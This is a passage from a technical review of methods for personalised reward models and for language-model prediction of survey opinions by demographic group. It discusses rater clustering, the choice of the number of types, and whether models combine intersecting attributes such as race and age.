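The number of prototypes made almost no difference when the data were real people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers attribute this to how such data are collected. Raters followed a strict rubric, and those who disagreed too often with the research team were dropped. In a similar dataset of image comparisons, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time. Data like these can't show whether the wider population contains distinct types, because the collection process removed much of the disagreement.

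In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) reran PAL on users from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed open to personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. PAL did worse than an ordinary reward model fine-tuned for everyone.

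In a preliminary student project, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 of the Reddit raters into two clusters and trained a reward model for each cluster.

| Study and data | One model for everyone | With learned types |
|---|---|---|
| *PAL*, Reddit summaries | 59.3% | 59.7% with 5 prototypes, 59.5% with 10 |
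| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, 3-billion-parameter model | 69.0% | 60.6% |
| Ryan and colleagues, Chatbot Arena, 8-billion-parameter model | 68.3% | 56.7% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, 3-billion-parameter model | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| Ryan and colleagues, PRISM, 8-billion-parameter model | 64.3% | 54.2% |
| Shashidhar and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 52.1% | 53.2% and 52.7% for the two clusters |

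In the rerun, the ordinary reward model had an advantage unrelated to types because it trained on the unfiltered datasets, which contain far more comparisons. PAL's large losses therefore don't show that types are harmful. The student project's gains are about one point or less, with no error bars, and it didn't report the shared model's accuracy for each cluster. These results give no good evidence that sorting real raters into types improves predictions of their choices.

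### PREC, which clusters people from sparse feedback

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces PREC, a method that tries to make clustering work with few answers per person. It is designed for companies that can't safety-test a separate robot controller for every user. The company chooses K based on how many controllers it can check.

PREC first trains an encoder, a network that summarises the robot's movements, on unlabelled data pooled from all users. It then freezes the encoder and adds K small reward models on top. Because the encoder is trained without the users' labels, errors in those labels can't distort it.

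Next, EM assigns each user to one cluster and retrains the reward models. In PREC, every user also counts towards all the other clusters with a weight of 0.05, which the researchers call a leak. Without the leak, a cluster that briefly has two members would train on those two alone and might learn their quirks. The researchers prove that no round of this procedure reduces its single objective, a lower bound on the likelihood of the labels.

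The leak resembles partial pooling in that small clusters borrow proportionally more. With 30 users, a cluster of 15 gets about 5% of its training weight from outsiders, while a cluster of two gets 41%. Unlike the weights in partial pooling, these percentages don't fall as data accumulate. A type with 2% of all users would get 71% of its training weight from outsiders whether it had 20 members or 20,000.

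The tests used four simulated robots and 30 scripted users, each of whom labelled 50 short clips of movement as good or bad. Each user gave different weights to three features, such as stability, direction and speed. The table gives the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that users' true weights are much closer to those of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster.

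| Method | 2 clusters | 3 clusters | 5 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |
| Separate model for each user, then clustering | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Best alternative, given the true features | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

PREC barely beat a simple method that was given the three relevant features when there were two clusters, but scored twice as high as that method when there were five. Methods that first model each user separately have to estimate 30 sets of preferences from 50 labels each, and their errors matter more when the clusters are closer together. PREC instead pools the labels within each cluster while it is still assigning users to clusters.

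The leak helped most where some users were badly served. Removing it lowered the average score of the worst-off 30% of users on all four robots. On one robot the score fell from 0.48 to 0.36, but on another it fell by only 0.01.

Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels per user in tests on one robot. With 10 to 50 labels, PREC gave users better results on average than a single controller or individual controllers. But for the worst-off users, the single controller was best or close to best when labels were few. With 500 labels per user, individual controllers had the highest average.

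These results come from robots that run and hop, and from scripted users who score movement on three known features. No human took part, and preferences about text may depend on many more features. The scripted users also rated single clips rather than comparing two. PREC is good evidence that joint clustering can recover known groups from sparse data, but it provides little evidence about whether people's preferences over chatbot responses form such groups.

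### Lost types, unlucky starts and the choice of K

EM can miss a small type even when K is large enough to include it. Suppose 2% of raters belong to a rare type, and none of the starting models fits their preferences. The first expectation step scatters them among clusters where other raters outnumber them. Each retrained model then fits the majority in its cluster, so no model fits the rare type well enough for EM to group its members together.

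Even if the model has learned the rare type's reward function, its members are hard to recognise. Standard EM starts each of them at odds of 1 to 49, because the type makes up 2% of the population. Three answers consistent with the type multiply those odds by 64, which raises them to only about 1.3 to 1, or a probability of 57%. Hard assignment that ignores the types' sizes removes this disadvantage, but it more often puts members of common types in the rare one after a few unusual answers.

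The result also depends on the starting models. If two of three starting models resemble the largest type, EM may split that type's members between them and fit the third to two smaller types at once. Small changes to the assignments may not improve the fit, so EM can stop there. PREC's proof shows that no round makes its objective worse, but the algorithm can still stop at a poor solution. The usual precaution is to run EM from many starting points and keep the solution that best predicts comparisons left out of training.

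Setting K, the number of types, too low forces people with different preferences to share a reward function, while setting it too high leaves less data for each model and makes it harder to tell which type each person belongs to. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) demonstrated this trade-off in *The Sign Estimator* when they reran the EM algorithm from MaxMin-RLHF. They drew 4,000 raters from a pool of language-model imitations of 200 real Americans and gave each rater five comparisons. Each imitation was based on the person's answers to about 500 survey questions.

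A mixture with two types did better than a single reward model, but results got worse with three and five types. Aouad and colleagues suggest two possible causes, which they didn't test separately: each type had too little data, or EM stopped at a poor solution. Five comparisons per rater is few. If 30% of pairs separated the types, the average rater would have seen only 1.5 such pairs.

The best K was therefore the number of types the data could support, not the number of distinct tastes in it, since each of the 200 imitated people had their own. The study scored how well each method recovered the population's average preferences, not those of each type, so a larger K might still have helped some minorities. A method that ignored who made each comparison was better at recovering the average than every version of EM.

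A developer can choose K, the number of types, by testing the model on people left out of training, using some of each person's comparisons to infer their type and the rest to score the predictions. As with low-rank models, better predictions for a small type barely change the average score, so the developer should also compare scores for the worst-predicted raters at each K.

### Learned types and demographic labels

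Types may be unrelated to demographic cells. If 60% of every cell prefers brief answers and 40% prefers detailed ones, a mixture model can be very useful for users whose past choices reveal their type. But it predicts the same 60/40 split for women over 65 as for men under 30, so knowing a user's cell doesn't help predict their preference.

This is an argument for replacing demographic labels with types in systems that serve individuals. The system infers types from people's choices, so it doesn't need to ask about religion or ethnicity. Types also separate people who have the same demographic labels but different preferences.

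The evidence that types predict better than labels is indirect. Ryan and colleagues conclude that a user's past choices are more useful than demographics. But in their PRISM test, PAL scored 56.8% and 54.2% with the two smaller language models, while the same models prompted with the user's demographics scored 55.0% and 54.1%. Those differences are within the margins of error, and only PAL involved training. Past choices had a larger advantage over demographics, 57.8% compared with 53.9%, when a 70-billion-parameter model was shown examples of the user's choices, but that method didn't use types.

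Labels are more useful than inferred types before a person has made any choices. They are also the only basis for predicting an unseen cell, and they let a developer choose a response for a whole group. Without labels, a rare type concentrated in one small religious group looks like scattered noise.

The two can work together if the EM formula uses the cell's shares instead of the population's. Suppose the rare type makes up 2% of all raters but 60% of that small religion. A member then starts with odds of 1.5 to 1 of belonging to the type, instead of 1 to 49, and three answers consistent with the type raise the odds to 96 to 1. Partial pooling can estimate the shares for a cell with few raters.

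A label used this way quickly loses influence as a user makes choices. If 70% of a cell belongs to type 1, the label sets the odds at 2.3 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single answer on a pair that separates the types. A new user gets the cell's prediction at first, but someone whose tastes are unusual for the cell can correct it with a few choices.

None of these studies estimated how common each type is in different demographic cells, so the combined method remains untested on real intersections. A developer could test it by learning types from raters who made many comparisons, then checking whether the estimated share of each type in a cell predicts the choices of other people in that cell. The test raters would need demographic labels even if the model uses only types. Without those labels, high average accuracy for each type could hide a cell whose members the model regularly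 assigns to the wrong type.

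## Language models told, or shown, which group to predict

Every method so far learns about groups only from recorded choices. A language model can also draw on its training text, which includes a great deal written by and about different kinds of people. A developer can show the model some of a group's answers, or describe the group in the prompt, and ask for a prediction. Because a description can name any combination of attributes, describing the group could work especially well for small and unseen cells, but only if the model uses every part of the description. Most of the evidence suggests that current models do not.

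### Learning from a few of a group's answers

*Group Preference Optimization* adds a separate transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to a frozen language model. The transformer reads pairs. One half of each pair is the language model's embedding of a question with one possible answer, and the other half is the share of the group that chose that answer. Each training step has four parts:

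1. Pick one of the training groups at random.
2. Split its data at random into examples and test items, varying the number of examples from step to step.
3. Give the transformer the embeddings and shares for the examples, but only the embeddings for the test items.
4. Adjust the transformer so that the group's true shares on the test items become more probable.

The transformer trains on many groups and learns how a group's answers to some questions predict its answers to others. It might learn that groups who favour stricter gun laws also tend to worry about climate change. It can then predict a new group's answers from only a few examples, without further training.

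The tests, from 2023, covered 22 American demographic groups, using OpinionQA's 500 questions from the Pew panel, and 14 countries, using 2,554 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The researchers trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. The method received 15 examples from each new group when the underlying model was Alpaca 7B and 20 when it was Llama 2 13B. Its average score for how closely predicted answer shares matched real ones was 7.1% higher than the next-best method's for the American groups and 8.4% higher for the countries.

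On the American groups, the next-best method was fine-tuning the language model to learn from examples in its prompt. Without that fine-tuning, putting the examples in the prompt gave worse predictions than telling the model nothing about the group. Separate reward models trained on each group's 15 or 20 examples also did poorly, perhaps because they overfitted.

The test was easier than predicting for a small cell. The training groups had answered the same questions, so the transformer could learn the usual answer to each and adjust it for the new group. The examples also summarised the answers of whole groups, so the transformer was not trained on examples as noisy as those from a cell of 30 women over 65. Training it on small random samples from each group might teach it to rely less on noisy examples, which would be a learned form of partial pooling.

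The researchers also tested the method on individuals, taking 100 people from each of 15 surveys and 30 answers from each person. Twelve of each person's answers served as examples and the other 18 as the test. The method was more accurate than the alternatives, including prompts that listed several of the person's attributes, such as age, income and religion. But it adapted to each person's own answers, so this doesn't show that it could predict answers for a combination of attributes.

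### Training on descriptions of groups

Suh and colleagues used the same 22 American groups in 2025, but named the group instead of giving examples. They did not run *Group Preference Optimization* for comparison. Their prompt asks, say, which part of the United States the respondent lives in, gives the answer "South", and then poses the survey question. The language model assigns a probability to the letter of each answer option. Training minimises

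Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)],

averaged over groups and questions, where p(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a and q(a) is the model's probability for it. The sum is zero only when the two distributions match.

Suh and colleagues reduced Llama 2 7B's error from 0.173 to 0.106 by training it on the share of each group that chose each answer. Training it on only each group's most popular answer reduced the error to 0.163.

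Their dataset, SubPOP, has 3,229 training questions from Pew, which yield about 70,000 group-question pairs. The table shows errors on OpinionQA, whose questions were not in the training data, measured by Wasserstein distance. This measure resembles total variation but gives a mistake more weight the further it moves people along an ordered scale, for example from "very likely" to "very unlikely".

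| Language model | Best prompt, no training | After fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 39% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 37% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 32% |

The paper reports reductions of 32–46%, but its listed scores give 32–40% when each model's best prompt is the baseline. Predicting equal shares for every option gives an error of 0.178, and sampling noise alone gives about 0.031. The fine-tuned models are therefore much better than guessing, but their error is still about three times what noise alone would produce. The gains were similar on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs.

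Suh and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B on 23 groups that were not in the training data. For these groups, fine-tuning closed an average of 43% of the gap between the original error and the sampling noise, compared with 47% for the 22 training groups. It closed 45% for four age bands, even though no training group was defined by age. It helped least for people whose race was recorded as "other" (28%) and for Orthodox Christians (30%).

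The model could have made these gains by learning how Americans answer surveys in general, without using the label. To check, the researchers compared the model's predictions for each level of education with the real answers of people at every other level. Real people's answers differ more as the gap in education widens. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels after training on only two, but the original model did not. So the label affects the fine-tuned model's predictions in roughly the right way.

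### Unseen countries and a test with the wrong label

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much of the improvement depends on the label. They trained with the same loss on 46 countries and 150 questions from the World Values Survey. They tested the models on African and medium-income countries that were not in the training data, and on questions about new topics. They then repeated the tests with a randomly chosen wrong country in each prompt.

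Training raised the average similarity between Llama 3 8B Instruct's predictions and real answers from 0.613 to 0.823, where 1 is a perfect match. When given the wrong country's name, the trained model still scored 0.786, so about 82% of the improvement did not depend on naming the right country. Across the seven models, this share ranged from 47% to 90%. Much of what the models learned was how people everywhere tend to answer, or how to express a prediction as a spread of probabilities.

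The same model scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries, but only 0.78 on new questions in familiar countries. Cao and colleagues also found that the predictions varied less between countries than the real answers did.

For an intersection, this check would need at least two swaps. A tester could change "women over 65" to "men over 65" and then to "women under 30", and see whether accuracy falls each time. If only one swap lowered accuracy, the model would be using only one of the attributes.

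None of the three studies tested a model on an unseen intersection of groups it had trained on. The unseen American groups were each defined by a single attribute, and countries don't overlap. Suh and colleagues list intersections among their open questions.

### Prompts with two or three attributes

Rennard and Xypolopoulos did test intersections, though without fine-tuning. They asked eight language models to divide 1,000 hypothetical people with a given profile among the answers to a Pew question. The profiles had one, two or three attributes, and the models produced about 21 million sets of answer shares. The researchers compared these shares with the answers of real respondents who had the same attributes.

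To find out which attributes a model was using, they looked at its errors. A model distorts each group's answers differently. If it uses both attributes in a prompt about women over 65, its error should combine the distortions for women and for older people. If it uses only one attribute, its error should match the distortion for that group. Suppose the errors on a three-option question, in percentage points, are as follows.

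| Prompt | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| People over 65 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Sum of the two | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Women over 65 | +9 | −8 | −1 |

The last row has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the first row, the error for women, and 0.59 with the sum, so "one alone" is the closer match. Rennard and Xypolopoulos made this comparison for every pair of attribute values and every question.

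As in the contest for real respondents, "one alone" can win by luck, so the researchers again created artificial cases for comparison. They generated errors whose source they knew and added the variation they had measured between repeated runs of the same prompt. "One alone" won 40.3% of contests when the true error was exactly the sum, and 84.3% when the error came from one attribute. GPT-4o mini's rate was 78.4%, or 87% of the way from the first figure to the second.

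The table gives the results for all eight models. The index runs from 0, for a model that adds both attributes, to 1, for a model that uses only one. The end points are calculated from each model's variation between runs.

| Language model | Pairs, "one alone" wins | Index for pairs | Triples, full sum wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
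| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

For profiles with three attributes, the test was whether the full sum explained the error better than any single attribute or pair. It would do so in 67.2% of cases for a perfectly additive model and in 6.6% for a model that used one attribute. The actual figures, 7.8% to 10.0%, are close to the one-attribute figure. In at least 90% of cases, one or two of the attributes explained the error better than the sum of all three.

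GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both from 2026, behaved much like the older and smaller models. The evidence on them is thinner, because they answered questions from only two of the 15 survey waves, on crime and on science, and the triples they were tested on covered only age, gender, race and income.

### Could the contest be misleading?

The main complication is that a model makes some of the same errors whichever group the prompt describes. Even the error for an unrelated attribute had a median similarity of 0.84 to the error for the pair of attributes, compared with 0.94 for the sum of the two single-attribute errors and 0.96 for the better single attribute. The sum also counts the shared errors twice. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos removed the extra copy and recalculated the end points, the index still ranged from 0.80 to 0.95.

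They also estimated the weight of each attribute's error in the pair's error, as they had for real respondents' opinions. For the models, the two weights added up to about 1, and the larger one was typically 88% of the total. A large common error would push the total towards 1 even in a model that combined attributes perfectly, so a total near 1 is weaker evidence than it seems. But in cells where the two attributes' errors were nearly unrelated, GPT-4o mini's total was 1.02, while a rough calculation gives at least 1.5 for a model that added attributes.

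A version of the contest that doesn't use errors is more convincing. It compares how far GPT-4o mini's answers move from its own answers for an average American. The sum won only 9.3% of these contests, whereas a perfectly additive model with the same noise would have won 29.7%. For real respondents in the same cells, the score was within five points of what perfect additivity would give.

The results show that, for these prompts, the models don't combine attributes nearly as evenly as real opinions do. The second attribute may still have some effect, because a model that gave it a small weight would also do worse in this comparison.

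### The attributes that models lose

Using only one attribute would do less damage if models kept the one that mattered more. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that models kept the attribute that set real respondents further apart from the population on the given question in 53% to 58% of cases, compared with the 50% to 52% expected by chance.

The models underweighted race and religion the most, although these attributes have the largest average effects on real opinions. Across the five models with full data, race prevailed 9.5 percentage points less often than it should have and religion 5.0 points less often, while gender prevailed 12.5 points too often. The shortfall for race appeared on all 15 topics, including a survey wave about racial issues.

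The errors were largest for minority groups. In GPT-4o mini, the identities of Black, Hispanic, Asian, mixed-race, atheist and Jewish respondents prevailed 19 to 23 points less often than they should have, while "white" prevailed 16 points too often. A prediction for Black Republicans may therefore be close to a prediction for Republicans in general. On the two waves that allow a comparison, the shortfall for race was slightly smaller in GPT-5.5 than in the older models, but not in Claude Sonnet 5.

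Developers train chatbots to avoid racial and religious stereotypes, but this safety training doesn't appear to cause most of the shortfall for race in Llama 3.1 8B. The shortfall was already 10.8 points before the model was trained as a chatbot, and that training changed it by only 0.6 points. Mistral 7B gave similar results. The cause could be different in closed models such as GPT-5.5, whose developers don't release the versions from before chatbot training.

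### Better prompts did not help

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to take both attributes into account. For GPT-4o mini, this moved the "one alone" rate from 79.4% to 79.5%, and asking the model to reason step by step gave 79.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with both instructions, as its rate rose from 79.7% to 83.1% and 85.5% respectively.

The way of collecting answers also made little difference. Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models answer as one person at a time instead of estimating shares for 1,000 people, and read the answer probabilities directly from some models. "One alone" won between 75% and 83% of contests in every version. They did not test long life stories or interview transcripts, which might give a model more to combine than a list of labels.

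### Most of the error comes from single attributes

Most of the error in models' predictions for intersecting subgroups is already present with one attribute, so a failure to combine attributes cannot explain most of it. GPT-4o mini's average total variation distance from real answers was 0.212 for one attribute, 0.238 for two and 0.269 for three, and sampling noise accounts for part of the rise.

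Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried doing the combining themselves. They took the model's predictions for the two single-attribute groups and calculated

q(women) + q(over 65) − q(population),

where each q is a predicted set of answer shares. The average error rose slightly, from 0.238 to 0.247. When they put real survey shares into the same formula, it fell to 0.062. That figure flatters the formula, because women over 65 are among the respondents in both broader groups. But even with separate respondents for the broader groups and the cell, the error was only 0.106, as the earlier additivity test found.

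For single-attribute groups, GPT-4o mini predicts that men and women differ from the population by an average of 7.4 points, when the real figure is 3.9, and it nearly doubles the effect of party. Its predicted differences by race are the right size on average, but individual predictions can be far off. On a question about job worries, Hispanic respondents differed from the population by 23 points, while the model predicted no difference.

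Newer models can become more accurate without getting better at combining attributes. GPT-5.5's errors were 34–38% lower than GPT-4o mini's on the same questions, but its contest results were about the same.

### Building crossed groups at prediction time

*Demographic Pluralism*, from September 2026, reports much more encouraging results for groups defined by several attributes. It always defines groups by age and gender, and a language model chooses whether to add education, religion or ethnicity for each country and question. An average of 32 groups remain after filtering. A language model writes a short persona for each group, then several different opinions that such a person might hold. For example, one fictional Belgian considers Germany's influence in the European Union too great in one opinion and about right in another. A language model then predicts answer shares from each opinion,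 and the method averages these shares within each group and across groups.

For whole countries, *Demographic Pluralism* reduced the error by 8% to 26% compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines language models trained on text from different communities. The error is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero for a perfect match. On new questions, *Demographic Pluralism* also beat the fine-tuning method of Cao and colleagues on three of four language models, without using any survey answers. Fine-tuning still had the lowest error overall, with 0.217 on Mistral 7B, compared with 0.292 for *Demographic Pluralism*.

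The researchers then checked the individual groups against survey respondents with the same attributes, and found matching data for 79% of the groups. Generating several opinions per group gave an average error of 0.267, compared with 0.381 for a version that generated one. Some of the error is probably sampling noise, because a survey of about 1,000 people split among 32 groups leaves roughly 30 in each.

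### How far the two results conflict

One study finds that extra attributes add almost nothing, while the other finds lower errors for groups with several attributes. But the second study compares several opinions with one opinion for the same groups. Both versions receive the same description, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model uses the whole description.

Averaging predictions from several generated opinions could help even if the model ignored the group. Suppose half of a group prefers response A. A single opinion might lead the model to predict 90%, which is 40 points too high. If a second opinion leads it to predict 10%, the average is 50%, which is right. The results fit this explanation, since at the country level the improvement came mainly on questions where no answer had more than 60% support.

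*Demographic Pluralism* also reports that adding religion and ethnicity to age and gender reduced the country-level error by 0.199 on questions about health and the environment, but by only 0.023 on the full set of questions. The first reduction is large, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the added attributes from the effect of averaging more opinions, since more attributes also mean more groups.

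The studies are compatible because a model can rely mostly on one attribute in each prompt while an average over many prompts gets closer to the real spread of opinion. The studies also used different language models, and one covers only the United States while the other covers many countries. Testing "one alone" against the sum for the groups in *Demographic Pluralism* would show whether its longer personas make models combine attributes better.

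The method's assumption that attributes are independent is a separate problem, which affects the groups' estimated sizes but not their predicted opinions. For combinations as rare as Black Republicans, it would overestimate the number of people about sevenfold. The assumption did little harm in the reported tests, where giving every group equal weight worked best overall. But equal weights can be far from realistic. In the Belgian example, the largest group's estimated share is about 750 times that of the smallest.

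The filter for implausible combinations may matter more for small groups. It removed nearly half of the combinations that had a non-zero estimated share. The paper acknowledges that the filter can exclude real minority intersections, and the method then makes no prediction for them.

### Different wordings of the same identity

Predictions can also change when a prompt describes the same group in different words. Suh and colleagues compared three formats before fine-tuning: a survey question with its answer, a first-person statement such as "I currently reside in the South", and an instruction to answer as someone who lives there.

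| Language model | Question and answer | First-person statement | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.193 | 0.195 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.162 | 0.158 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.143 | 0.209 |

The figures are errors on OpinionQA, where predicting equal shares for every option would give an error of 0.178. With Llama 3 70B, one wording was clearly better than that baseline and another was clearly worse. Mistral 7B was much less sensitive to wording. A developer can't tell which wording is best for an unseen cell without real answers from similar groups.

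The order of attributes matters less. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos reversed it, Gemma 2 9B kept the same attribute in 76% of cells and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88%. They explain the changes as near-ties. Even two runs of the same prompt on GPT-4o mini differed by an average of 0.119 in total variation distance, so anyone comparing wordings needs to average over several runs or many questions.

All these prompts state the identity outright. A chatbot often has only indirect cues, such as a name, a dialect or the subject of a question, and a model may respond differently to a Hispanic name than to the word "Hispanic".

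### Would training on crossed groups help?

None of these studies fine-tuned a language model on intersecting groups and then tested whether it combined attributes. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after chatbot training doesn't test this, because that training did not teach the model survey answers for particular groups.

Pew publishes individual responses, so the data for such a test exist, and Suh and colleagues note that their approach could use finer groups. Forming the 405 pairs of attribute values from the earlier analysis for all 3,229 training questions would give up to 1.3 million training examples, about 18 times as many as SubPOP has. Many of these examples would be based on very few respondents. SubPOP gives every group the same number of examples, so a group of 20 respondents would count as much as one of 2,000 unless the developer weighted groups by size. The test would also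 have to withhold some pairs entirely and remove their members from the broader groups.

Without crossed training data, a developer could fine-tune a model on single-attribute groups, ask it about women, older people and the whole population separately, and combine the three answers with the formula above. Adding up a model's own predictions didn't help before because of its errors on single attributes, but fine-tuning reduces those errors by about a third. The sum would miss real interactions between attributes, but race and religion would still affect the prediction when a second attribute is present. Training on crossed groups would justify the extra data only if it predicted withheld cells better than this sum.
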